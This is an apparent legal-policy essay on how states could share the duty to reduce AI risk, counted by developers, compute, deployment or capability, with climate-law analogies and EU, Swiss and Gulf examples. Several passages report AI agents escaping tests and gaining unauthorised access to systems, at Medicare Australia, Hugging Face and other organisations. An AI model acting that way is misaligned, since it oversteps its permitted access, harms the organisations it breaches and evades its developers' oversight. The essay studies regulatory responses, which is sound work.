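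A state in the Convention system that hosts an AI developer could face a similar demand to assess what a model might do abroad before allowing its release. The Norwegian organisations were acting for people in Norway, and carbon dioxide from a German furnace warms Norway too. But harm from an AI model may stay in the country where someone misuses it, so residents of the host state would need evidence that foreign use of the model also endangered them. People harmed abroad would face the same obstacle as the applicants from Portugal.

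## Counting by developers and compute in the United States and the Gulf

Norway had to estimate the effects its oil and gas would have abroad because it licensed the drilling. By similar reasoning, a state might owe a larger share of the duty to reduce AI risk if it hosts the companies that train the most capable models, or the data centres where they train them. The United States leads on both measures. The Gulf states train hardly any frontier models but are building enormous data centres, so their share would be small if based on developers and much larger if based on compute.

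### Where the frontier developers are

If states divided the duty by counting developers, nearly all of it would fall on the United States and China. These two countries account for nearly all the computing power behind frontier models, according to the writer Dror Poleg's figures through August 2026, which use a database from the research institute Epoch AI. The bank MUFG's newsletter *The AI Weekly* (2026) cites an analysis in which American developers produced about 70% of the most compute-intensive language models of recent years.

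Each country's count depends on how large a model must be to be included. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026) includes every system that took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train. Training such a system costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, which many companies can afford. A country with ten modest start-ups could therefore have a higher count than one with a single frontier laboratory, even though the laboratory is the greater concern.

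Joint projects are also difficult to count. Suppose an American company and an Emirati university train a model together, and the company does most of the work. Our World in Data assigns each system to the country of the main organisation, so it would credit the United States with the whole model. Poleg splits joint models equally between countries, so the United Arab Emirates would be credited with half. Neither method is wrong, but a small state that contributed a few researchers would want to know which one the other states meant to use.

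### What the host state can do

The best argument for counting developers is that the host state has powers over them that no other state has. It can inspect a company's offices, demand its records, order it to stop training and require it to hold a licence. Other states can restrict a model once it is released, as the EU does with foreign models on its market, but they have little control over it before then.

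This fits the "capacity to influence" that the International Court of Justice considers when it decides how much care a state owes. The argument doesn't depend on current American law, because Congress could create a power to inspect developers if none exists, whereas the Swiss parliament could not send inspectors to California.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, accessed non-public files without authorisation on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Most of the dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on emails and text messages that the government later released.

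| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the United States) | The agent reaches the files |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for tips from the public |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline |
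| 19 September | The offices of the prime minister and several other ministers learn of the incident |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes it public |
| 6 October | OpenAI answers questions at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney |
| 23 November | A minister releases almost 100 pages of documents |

OpenAI therefore took 83 days to notify Australia, about four weeks of them after its staff had recorded the incident. At the hearing, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and said the company had learnt that "it is better to inform, even with partial information" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026).

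Australia could hardly have prevented this by regulating AI products. The model was unreleased, and the agent lacked the safeguards that OpenAI normally puts on its public models. OpenAI found the incident by searching records that only it had, covering billions of test and training runs. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon accepted Australia might never have discovered the breach without the company's email. The United States could have required OpenAI to confine its agents during tests and to report any escape within days. Those rules might well have prevented the breach, or at least shortened the delay.

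Australia had some ability to protect itself, though. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* describes the portal as a dated system, and the minister responsible has since asked for its data to be moved to a better-protected platform. Albanese wanted investigators to find out why government systems had failed to detect the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). A criminal could presumably have used the same weakness, so Australia had reason to fix it even without the risk from AI agents.

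But OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations around the world of incidents involving its agents. One rule for the developer might have protected all of them, instead of leaving each to find and repair its own weaknesses. That is a good reason to put the safeguard in the United States. Who should pay for it is a separate question, just as the state where emissions can be cut most cheaply may not be the one that owes the cut.

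The incident also gives only modest support for a legal duty. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patient records, and Services Australia rated the impact as low. Even if Australia and the United States were parties to the Convention, the incident would probably fall well short of the severity that the European Court of Human Rights requires under Article 8. It is still useful as evidence of which state could have acted earliest.

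The United States could argue that the test was exempt under the Council of Europe's AI treaty because it was research on an unreleased system. Australia would have to reply that testing an agent with internet access could interfere with human rights, which is harder to argue when the agent reached only statistics and internal files. The exemption is widest when only the developer, and perhaps its host state, can see what is happening.

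Australia plans AI safety legislation for 2027 and is considering a duty to report AI-related security incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome. Under such a duty, the notification could have come weeks earlier. The duty would still rely on the company to find its own mistakes, unless the United States or another state with access to the records also checked for them.

### How much compute each country has

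One advantage of counting compute is that chips are physical objects. Someone can look for a data centre in satellite images or customs forms, but a model is harder to find because it is only a file.

In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz and colleagues found that the United States hosted around 75% of the world's AI supercomputer performance in March 2025, and China around 15%. But they estimated that their data covered only 10 to 20% of the total. China's share in the same data was about 40% at the start of 2022, though they could not tell whether that peak was real.

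The choice of unit also affects the comparison. Those percentages imply that the United States had five times as much compute as China. Pilz and colleagues also converted the systems into equivalents of the H100, an AI chip made by the American company Nvidia. By that measure, the United States had 850,000, China 110,000 and the European Union 50,000, so the American lead over China was nearly eight to one. The conversion counts the fast, less precise arithmetic that newer chips can do. If states divided a duty in proportion to compute, China would prefer to measure it in H100 equivalents.

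Newer figures come from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which traces AI chips through customs records. It estimated in October 2026 that 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The two projects measured different things in different ways, so the lower Chinese figure doesn't necessarily mean that China has fallen behind since 2025.

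Customs records are unreliable because smugglers falsify them. In April 2026 Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of all Chinese compute. If each declared chip increased a state's duty, the state would have another reason not to declare its chips.

### The four states behind one chip

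States could count a chip by its location, its owner, its renter or its maker.

Epoch AI calculates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. The US share by ownership is therefore at least 71%. Epoch AI notes that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use, so owners and renters need separate counts.

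A single foundry in Taiwan makes the chips that supply almost all the computing power behind leading models, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). If the duty were divided by chip manufacture, Taiwan would have an enormous share, even though the foundry does not know how customers will use its chips and cannot supervise a training run. It could, however, refuse to supply a customer.

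The choice makes little difference to the United States, which has over 70% of compute by both location and ownership. It matters much more to states in the middle of the chain, such as Malaysia, where Chinese developers rent a great deal of compute. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that about a fifth of China's compute supply in November 2026 came from data centres abroad. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, forecast about 24% for the end of the year, according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*.

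If the lower estimate is right and 10% of the world's compute is in China, and if that is four-fifths of what Chinese developers use, they use about 12.5% in total. Counting by renter would move the extra 2.5 percentage points from Malaysia and a few other hosts to China. This calculation is very rough because the two estimates come from different models. The change would be small for China, but Malaysia could lose most of its count.

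### Stargate UAE

The four answers can diverge widely for a project like Stargate UAE, the Gulf's best-known AI project. It is a planned 1-gigawatt data centre complex near Abu Dhabi. At full load it would use almost three times as much electricity as all the United Arab Emirates' data centres use now, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026). The Emirati company G42 is building it with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank.

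The partners expected the first 200 megawatts in 2026. El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* reports that this phase is almost finished, but The National found its progress unclear. Suppose the phase opens and OpenAI rents all of it to train a model.

| Connection to the chips | State | What that state could do |
|---|---|---|
| Location | United Arab Emirates | Inspect the site, set conditions for running it, or shut it down |
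| Ownership | United Arab Emirates if G42 owns the chips, United States if Oracle does | Tell the owner which customers to check or refuse |
| Rental | United States, as OpenAI's home | Regulate OpenAI's training wherever it takes place |
| Manufacture | United States for Nvidia's designs, Taiwan for most production | Restrict or attach conditions to the supply of chips |

Ownership is the hardest of these to establish. In *New update on Stargate UAE*, Varghese names Khazna Data Centers, a G42 company, as the developer of the complex, but a developer does not necessarily own the chips inside. If ownership decided each state's share, the partners could move all 200 megawatts from one state's count to the other's by signing a different contract.

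Counting by location would assign the United Arab Emirates 200 megawatts, while counting by rental would assign it none. If states used all four counts at once, they would count a 200-megawatt site as 800 megawatts, the same mistake as counting one tonne of carbon dioxide against Norway, Germany and Switzerland.

The United States has a good deal of control over the site even though it is in Abu Dhabi. The Emirates needed American permission to buy the chips, and got it partly by giving assurances that they would not fall into the wrong hands, according to The National's *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips* (2026). The first batch had arrived by May 2026.

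In July the Bureau of Industry and Security, the American export control agency, relaxed its rules for the United Arab Emirates. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* lists eight American companies, including OpenAI and Oracle, that may now receive advanced chips there without a licence. The agency keeps an officer in the country who works with the Emirati authorities to stop people from diverting the technology, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its AI buildout the Gulf controls* (2026).

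It would therefore be misleading to assign the whole duty to the Emirates just because the chips are there. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, a brief from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that American AI deals with the Emirates and Saudi Arabia vary greatly in how they balance American operational control against the host's sovereignty. To determine what the Emirates could have done, a court would have to look at the contract for the site in question.

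### A state's duty for activities on its soil

The location of chips has a clearer basis in law than the other three connections. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible after two British warships struck mines in its waters. Nobody proved that Albania had laid the mines, but the judges concluded that it must have known about them and had failed to warn the ships. They said a state must not knowingly let its territory be used for acts that violate the rights of other states.

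The rule binds the United States and the United Arab Emirates, although neither is a party to the European Convention on Human Rights. It requires only due diligence, so the Emirates would not be liable for everything that customers of a data centre in Abu Dhabi do. Another state would need a court with power over both states to bring a claim, since a government cannot usually sue another without its consent. The families of the hospital patients could not bring such a claim themselves.

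In the hospital example, the Emirates could say that it did not know what a Californian company was training in its data centre. That defence is reasonable if nothing looked suspicious, but weaker if a court expected governments to ask, as the International Court of Justice expects them to do about environmental risks.

Most AI harm may also be too slight for the old rule to cover. *From Compute to Coercion*, a paper abstract published by the National University of Singapore's law faculty, deals with cyberattacks, influence campaigns and surveillance that do damage without amounting to a use of force. International law often has little practical effect on such acts, and domestic liability usually comes only after the harm. The abstract proposes that states act earlier, through the companies that supply computing power.

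### Using cloud providers as a checkpoint

A cloud provider rents out computing power over the internet. It knows who pays the bill, can keep records, and can cut a customer off. In 2023, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed requiring compute providers to identify their customers and watch for risky activity, much as banks do. *From Compute to Coercion* presents such requirements as a way for states to meet their due diligence obligations, where they have any. The state would regulate the providers, which would themselves owe nothing under international law.

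A provider's duties would depend on how severe and likely the harm is, what the provider knows, how much it controls, what it can afford and how much leverage it has over the customer. The state might require it to check identities, preserve records, report certain high-risk activity or suspend a particular customer. For Stargate UAE, the Emirates could require the operator to keep a record of each large training run and be able to stop one.

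The United States has already tried something similar for its own purposes. On 16 November 2026 it issued a rule requiring companies to get a licence to supply chips to any data centre abroad that gives Chinese companies access to more than a small cluster, equivalent to roughly 760 H100s. According to ChinaTalk, a data centre that won't answer questions about its customers counts as a possible violator, and existing providers have ninety days to get licences.

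The American rule is evidence that a state can demand customer checks far beyond its borders if everyone wants its chips. But because the rule aims to slow China's AI development, it is poor evidence that states accept a duty to demand them. ChinaTalk also says it is unclear whether the government will enforce the rule, and notes that Chinese companies have obtained compute through apparently innocent intermediaries. As written, the rule doesn't cover data centres in the United States, so a Chinese company could rent compute there instead.

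Customer checks work best against someone who needs a lot of computing power and has something to hide. They would have done little in the Medicare case, because OpenAI would pass any identity check and a provider looking at its workload would probably have seen an ordinary test run. In the hospital example, the attacker was a customer of the AI company, not of the data centre, so the operator in Abu Dhabi might have seen only a legitimate Californian tenant. The developer is better placed to catch both kinds of harm, which favours counting developers over compute.

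Due diligence also does little for people who have already suffered harm. Tran (2026) argues in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* that liability rules confined to national territory are increasingly inadequate for AI, because developers, data and users are spread across borders. Tran looks for models in arrangements that pool risk and in other fields, including nuclear power, where the law channels claims to one designated party. A fund that pooled the risk could pay the Swiss families before anyone decided whether California's or Abu Dhabi's government had been careless. States would still have to agree on each one's share of the contributions.

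### Companies and computing can move

If a state's duty grew with the number of developers it hosted, the state would have a reason to discourage them, and they would have a reason to leave. Moving a headquarters may take little more than paperwork. If a company registered its parent company in another country but kept its engineers in San Francisco, a count based on headquarters would shift the whole duty for that company to the other country, even though the United States could still inspect the same offices.

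EnterpriseAM reports that G42 and its subsidiary Core42 can buy advanced American chips without a licence until 6 April 2027. After that, they must apply for approval unless they have become American companies. The rule doesn't define what becoming American involves. June Park, a political economist, told EnterpriseAM that it could mean moving headquarters, accepting an American parent or changing the shareholders. Any of these could alter the Emirates' count even if all the chips and engineers stayed in Abu Dhabi.

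Foreign investment also complicates the count. The Emirati fund MGX has backed OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and Core42 is expanding a data centre in New York State from 18 to 60 megawatts. Owning a small stake in a developer gives the Emirates much less influence than hosting one, so a sensible count would probably ignore it. States could count developers by where they train their models and make their safety decisions. Those sites are harder to move than a registered office, and inspectors would visit them anyway.

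Data centres are less mobile than companies because they need land and huge amounts of power. But new ones can be built elsewhere, and fast construction is one of the Emirates' main attractions. Strict rules in one state could therefore cause leakage, with new data centres going to states with weaker rules.

Computing work can also move while the chips stay where they are. Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the Emirates in March 2026. Jesse Marks, a consultant, told EnterpriseAM that a large cloud company can transfer work from a damaged site to another with relative ease, typically in a different country. A provider could presumably do the same to avoid an inspection. An annual count of a state's compute would miss such transfers, so the host state would need a right of access to the provider's records as well as to the building.

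States can even agree to give up their usual powers over a data centre. Since 2019 Estonia has kept copies of important government databases in a Luxembourg data centre that Luxembourg's officials cannot enter without Estonian permission. No Gulf state has such a "digital embassy" yet, but the Emirates has shown strong interest in the idea. If states used the arrangement for training AI models, the guest state should carry the part of the duty that covers what happens there, because the host would have agreed not to enter without permission.

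### Compute also counts harmless uses

The same chips can train a dangerous model or translate text. Suppose State C has 900 megawatts of compute for translation and film recommendations and 100 megawatts for frontier training, while State D has 300 megawatts, all for frontier training. C would carry 77% of a duty divided in proportion to total compute, but only 25% if the two states counted only compute for frontier training.

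The example is artificial, but the same problem arises in practice. Epoch AI points out that the top frontier laboratories are not using a lot of the world's AI compute. They may take a much larger share within a few years, which would make total compute a better guide to where frontier development happens. But powerful models can do harm during use as well as training, so counting only training would leave out too much.

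Governments could try to exclude safe uses, as the American rental rule does for chips that a company uses only to rank or suggest things, such as videos. But officials would have to know what each customer was running, which is hard to check. ChinaTalk reports that the operator of the two largest rented sites in Johor, Malaysia, gets 69% of its revenue from one technology company with a leading short-video platform, probably ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The exemption could apply to much of that work, or it could be used to hide model training on the same chips.

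A plain count would even penalise safety work. OpenAI told the Australian inquiry that a "low double-digit percentage" of its computing power now goes to making its models behave as intended. It is using around 7,000 chips to search its records for more incidents like the one in Australia. If each of those chips counted, the United States would owe more because an American company was trying to reduce the risk.

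## Counting by deployment in the European Union and Switzerland

Most states host no frontier developer and few of the chips used for frontier models. Their residents use models trained by companies elsewhere, much as Swiss shoppers buy goods made in foreign factories. Counting by deployment would give these states part of the duty because their residents use AI. This method would matter most for the European Union, which has a large market but relies heavily on foreign models. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, wants Europe to develop its own models faster so that it does not depend on American and Chinese ones, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*.

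### Why buyers might share the responsibility

The argument for counting use is that developers spend huge sums on training because they expect people to pay for the results. Without customers, they would eventually run out of investors willing to fund the next model. A country whose residents buy subscriptions therefore helps to cause whatever risk the training creates, even if the training takes place in California.

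Vidigal makes a similar argument about demand for imported goods in the version of his article that Columbia Law School published. The Court has let Swiss residents complain about imports but has not held Switzerland responsible for them. Residents could probably complain about AI too. For example, a patient who lives in Switzerland could complain that the government let hospitals use a foreign model without checking it. It is much harder to say how much of the model's risk belongs to Switzerland.

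Suppose a Californian developer spends $20 billion in a year. Customers supply $12 billion of that and investors supply the rest. Customers in State E pay $120 million, which is 1% of the developer's revenue. Four things would have to be true for E to bear 1% of the responsibility for the risks the developer creates:

- **Customers pay for everything.** In this example they pay for only 60%, so E has funded 0.6% of the spending. E's critics could reply that investors put in the rest only because they expect customers to pay them back later.
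- **Every dollar of revenue carries the same risk.** E's customers may mostly translate documents, while customers elsewhere use agents that can find weaknesses in software.
- **The risk shrinks when E buys less.** If all of E's customers left and the developer trained the same model anyway, their purchases made no difference to the risk from training.
- **The customers' states bear all the responsibility.** Consumption accounting does this when it assigns all the emissions from the glass jars to Switzerland. For AI, it would leave nothing for the state that could inspect the developer.

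If E corrects for the investors' money and the states assign half of the responsibility to the developer's host, E's share falls to 0.3% (1% × 0.6 × 0.5). The other two conditions could change it further, but nobody knows how to measure them. States could still agree that E should pay 1% of the cost of a joint inspectorate, because revenue is a convenient way to divide a bill, but that percentage would not measure how much risk E had caused.

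Revenue has its own problems. People who use a free version pay nothing, so E could have 3% of the users and 1% of the revenue. If the developer billed all its European customers through a subsidiary in Ireland, their payments would all count toward Ireland. Counting queries would avoid both problems, but a request for a recipe would then count as much as a request for help with a cyberattack.

### Risk without a customer

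Emissions from making goods rise and fall roughly with sales. If Swiss shoppers bought half as many jars, the German glassworks would burn about half as much gas making them. Some AI risks probably also grow with use. A developer with twice as many customers is likely to have more criminals among them, which increases the danger of misuse.

But a developer trains a model once, however many people use it afterwards. Suppose 60 of every 100 units of a developer's risk come from training, testing and its own use of its models, and the other 40 come from customers. If E's customers cause 1% of those 40 units and all of them leave, the total falls by only 0.4 units. Over several years, the lost revenue might also shrink training runs, which would reduce the other 60 units a little. But developers that are racing each other may borrow the money instead.

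The Hugging Face break-in shows that AI can pose a risk without a customer using it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from one of the company's tests and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. More than 700 agents took part, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role.

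Counting by deployment would divide responsibility for this break-in among the countries where OpenAI's customers live. Those customers' payments may have helped fund the test, but it could have gone ahead even if France had banned ChatGPT.

Other developers have had similar incidents. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Google announced in September that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a security test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). Together with the Medicare breach, these incidents are strong evidence against using deployment as the only basis. Deployment remains a sensible basis in cases of misuse by customers, such as the attack on the Swiss hospitals.

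### When the EU AI Act binds a foreign developer

The EU's AI Act already imposes duties on any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based and whether or not it charges for the model. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, traces this to Article 2, which defines the law's scope. According to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, providers from outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. In the hospital example, the Act would therefore bind the Californian company once it offered its model in Germany.

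According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), all providers must document their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including cyberattacks and loss of control over the model.

These duties do not grow with the number of European customers. A developer has to assess its whole model whether it earns 1% or half of its revenue in the EU. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If a developer earns €50 billion worldwide and €500 million of that in the EU, the Commission could fine it up to €1.5 billion, three times its European revenue. This gives the EU far more influence than its 1% of sales would suggest, although the developer might decide to leave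 such a small market.

This influence is a better legal reason to expect the EU to act than its share of revenue. Due diligence depends partly on a state's capacity to influence events, and a large market provides some of that capacity. But the Act assigns duties to companies, so it is not evidence that EU governments have accepted a share of the world's AI risk in proportion to their use. Similarly, the EU's border charge does not add the emissions from imported steel to the EU's own total.

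The EU can best control harm from the use of AI by regulating its own market. Since 2 December 2026, nobody may sell or use AI systems in the EU that generate sexual images of people without their consent, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Authorities can enforce the ban without knowing where the developer trained the system.

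### What the Commission can do since August 2026

Until the summer of 2026, the Commission largely depended on developers' goodwill. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that Anthropic had declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency about the risks of its Mythos model, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. A Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission would secure access to the model, if needed, once its new powers took effect.

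Those powers took effect on 2 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the Commission's AI Office can now demand information from developers and evaluate a model itself if the answers are insufficient. The Commission may interview a company's staff during an investigation (Fortune, 2026). It can also impose fines and have a developer restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it.

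| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 31 July | Commission officials say they are in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about the hacking incidents |
| 2 August | The enforcement powers take effect |
| 24 or 29 August | The AI Office sends its first formal requests for information |
| 14 October | Virkkunen says in Dublin that enforcement has started |
| 6 November | The Commission sends OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents |

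Foo reported the July talks in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. Mätzler's firm represents AI providers, so he may have seen the requests himself. Virkkunen said that about ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and some from China, received questions about safety, and about twenty received questions about copyright. Mondaq puts the copyright group at more than thirty.

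In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened, which affected Europe, which models were involved and what the companies had changed since (Diário de Notícias, *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

The Commission's steps so far are more safely called information requests than investigations. Some news coverage, including Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), described the Commission as investigating the two companies, but on 9 November Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists that requests for information always come first and that investigations were also possible. By 24 November there were no reports of an evaluation, a market restriction or a fine against a frontier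 developer. That day, Uuk's newsletter covered an open letter asking the European Council, which brings together the leaders of EU member states, to back the use of all three.

The signatories also pointed out that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and wanted the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, which will require staff. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in late July. Fortune reported that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor companies.

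More staff would only partly solve the problem of getting information. Virkkunen admitted that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, and said that developers sometimes do not know what their agents are doing. Soares says that OpenAI failed to file a report the Act required after its models escaped a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. A regulator in the customers' country can punish a company for not reporting an incident only if it finds out about the incident.

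### Does the Act cover a developer's own tests?

The break-in at Hugging Face also raised the question of whether the Act applied to the test. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation built around placing something on the market. It has exceptions for models that developers build and use solely for scientific research, and for research and testing before release. Constantin reports that lawyers think these exceptions put testing outside the Act.

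The Commission told Soares that the duties of the most advanced developers last from the start of a model's large pre-training run until the model is retired. But a Commission official gave a narrower answer in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The official said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but the Act would apply if a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

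The two statements are compatible if the early duties cover only models that the developer later sells. The official's rule would still be a poor way to prevent harm, because if the duties begin only when an agent escapes, the Commission cannot use them to make the developer build a stronger barrier beforehand.

A model that a company never sells is the hardest case. Pistillo suggests that the Act might still apply, because it also covers AI systems that a provider supplies "for own use in the Union". This could include an internal system that OpenAI's staff used for work in a European office, unless they were doing only scientific research. The Act can also apply when people in the EU use a system's output. Andrš agrees that companies cannot assume their unreleased models are exempt. Pistillo still calls the question open, and no court appears to have decided it.

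California addresses the same problem more directly. Pistillo notes that the state's Senate Bill 53 expressly requires large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. This is a reason to give the state that hosts the developer the main duty for tests and internal use. The EU could carry part of that duty if a court adopted the wider reading of the Act, but it would still rely on a company in San Francisco to send it the records.

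Soares also quotes Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, who sees market restriction as one of the Act's strongest tools but doubts that it is enough. A developer can announce that it has shut down the model and moved on to another. Pandit suggests that regulators could instead demand specific precautions, such as cutting models off from the internet until the developer has solved the safety problem. The model in the Hugging Face case was never for sale, so a rule like that would be much more useful than a sales ban in a similar case.

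### No 70% figure for Swiss AI

Imports account for an estimated 70% of Switzerland's greenhouse gas footprint, but there seems to be no comparable published estimate of the share of Swiss AI use that runs on foreign models. That share is presumably large, since the best-known chatbots come from American companies.

Even a good estimate would not show how much risk Switzerland's use of AI created. If 95% of Swiss queries went to American models, that would show only how dependent Switzerland was on them. A claimant in an AI case would have to point to particular uses, such as a hospital's reliance on a foreign model for its security, and ask what the government had done about them.

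Inside IT's *So will der Bund den Umgang mit KI regeln* (2026) reports that a planned inventory is meant to show where Swiss authorities use AI and where the risks lie. It would be a useful start, but it would not cover companies or private users.

### Switzerland's plans for AI law

Switzerland is not in the EU, so the AI Act does not give Swiss users the same protection. Inside IT reports that the Federal Council, the Swiss government, is relying mainly on implementing the Council of Europe's AI convention. Because the convention applies more to deployment than to development, a Swiss law that met only the convention's requirements would mainly cover the use of AI in Switzerland.

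The Swiss government has been cautious about going further. In July 2026 the responsible minister, Albert Rösti, said that international governance of AI was good if it was "minimal", according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland against global over-regulation of AI, says minister* (2026). Switzerland will host an international AI summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. Members of all six parliamentary groups want it to focus on global AI risks, according to Swissinfo's *Schweiz soll Risiken bei KI-Gipfel 2027 in Genf ins Zentrum stellen*.

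On 13 November, Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026) reported that the Federal Council had rejected a motion for international rules on serious AI risks, although it partly shared the aim. Six days later, the Federal Council said it was ready to accept other motions, which would have it work in Geneva towards minimum standards for the extreme risks of the most capable models. It gave no reasons, according to cash.ch's *Bundesrat nimmt Forderung nach Führung bei KI-Sicherheit an*, and the National Council, the larger chamber of parliament, still had to vote.

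Switzerland could hardly argue that foreign companies are beyond its reach, because it plans a law on platforms and search engines that would cover companies such as Google and Facebook. The law would require them to analyse the risks their services create for minors and take measures to reduce those risks. Swissinfo's *Switzerland plans tougher social media rules to protect youth* reports that the government is to present the bill by the end of June 2027. If Switzerland can require this of American platforms, it could also require American AI developers to assess the risks their models pose to Swiss hospitals.

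The practical difficulty is that the EU has about fifty times as many people as Switzerland, so a developer would lose much less by leaving Switzerland than by leaving the EU. Vidigal asks whether Switzerland could join the EU in a "climate club" whose members price carbon in similar ways and exempt each other from border charges. In a similar club for AI, Switzerland might accept the safety assessments that developers already prepare for the EU. Complying in Switzerland would then cost developers little, and Swiss regulators could ask for the same documents without building a large evaluation unit of their own.

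### Apertus

Switzerland also has its own open language model, Apertus, which the universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released in September 2025. Anyone can download it and run it on their own computers. It is not a frontier model, so it does not make Switzerland the host of a frontier developer.

If every Swiss office switched from ChatGPT to Apertus, Switzerland would import less AI but use just as much. Its deployment count would fall only if the count excluded Swiss models. The risk from frontier training in California would stay almost the same. Switching might still make Swiss users safer, because Swiss engineers could examine the model and offices could run it without sending data abroad.

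Apertus also makes Switzerland an exporter. The AI Act covers free models too, so at least some of its duties probably apply to the Swiss institutions when they offer Apertus in the EU. But the institutions have no customer list or sales figures for working out how much each country uses the model. If a German company downloads a copy and runs it in Berlin, a deployment count would assign that use to Germany, even if nobody in Zurich or Berlin has a record of it.

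## Counting by capability in the World Internet Conference proposal

Capability can mean the strength of a country's models or its ability to test models, enforce rules and pay for safety work. Switzerland is strong only in the second sense. Its model Apertus is too weak to make it a significant source of frontier risk, but it has money, good engineers and a working civil service, so it could do a lot to reduce the risks that other countries' models create.

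### Strong models and weak regulators

Suppose a frontier developer moves its engineers and model training to State F, a small, poor country with cheap electricity and only six officials who know much about AI. The scores below are invented and run from 0 to 100.

| | Strength of models | Ability to act | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 5 | 85 | 45 |
| State F | 90 | 10 | 50 |

A treaty that divided the duty by average score would require almost the same of both states, even though only F can order the developer to stop a training run. Switzerland could instead lend F thirty engineers and pay their salaries. It would make more sense to require F to license and inspect the developer, and to require Switzerland to help pay for the inspections.

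F could also raise its low score for ability by charging the developer a licence fee and using the money to hire inspectors. A treaty that permanently excused F because it had few officials would remove its main reason to hire them.

### What the World Internet Conference report specifies

The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity* (2025) proposes dividing AI duties partly by capability. Its recommendations are not binding on states. The conference is an organisation based in Beijing. According to China Daily (2025), its founders in 2022 included Alibaba, Tencent and an international association of mobile phone operators. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the expert group behind the report. Most of the other contributors work for Chinese companies,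 universities and institutes, though some are from Europe, Brazil and elsewhere.

The group complains that developing countries bear heavy compliance burdens but have hardly any influence on the rules. It cites a UN count of which states had joined seven major AI governance initiatives. Only 7 of the 193 UN member states had joined all seven, and 118 had joined none. This is a good argument for giving those 118 states a say but a weaker one for giving them lighter duties, since a state could have a full vote on a rule and still have to follow it.

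The group nevertheless recommends both. It would divide responsibility according to each country's "development level, technological capacity, and governance foundation". An appendix gives two precedents, the climate principle of common but differentiated responsibilities and the World Trade Organization's special and differential treatment, which gives developing countries easier terms, such as more time to comply.

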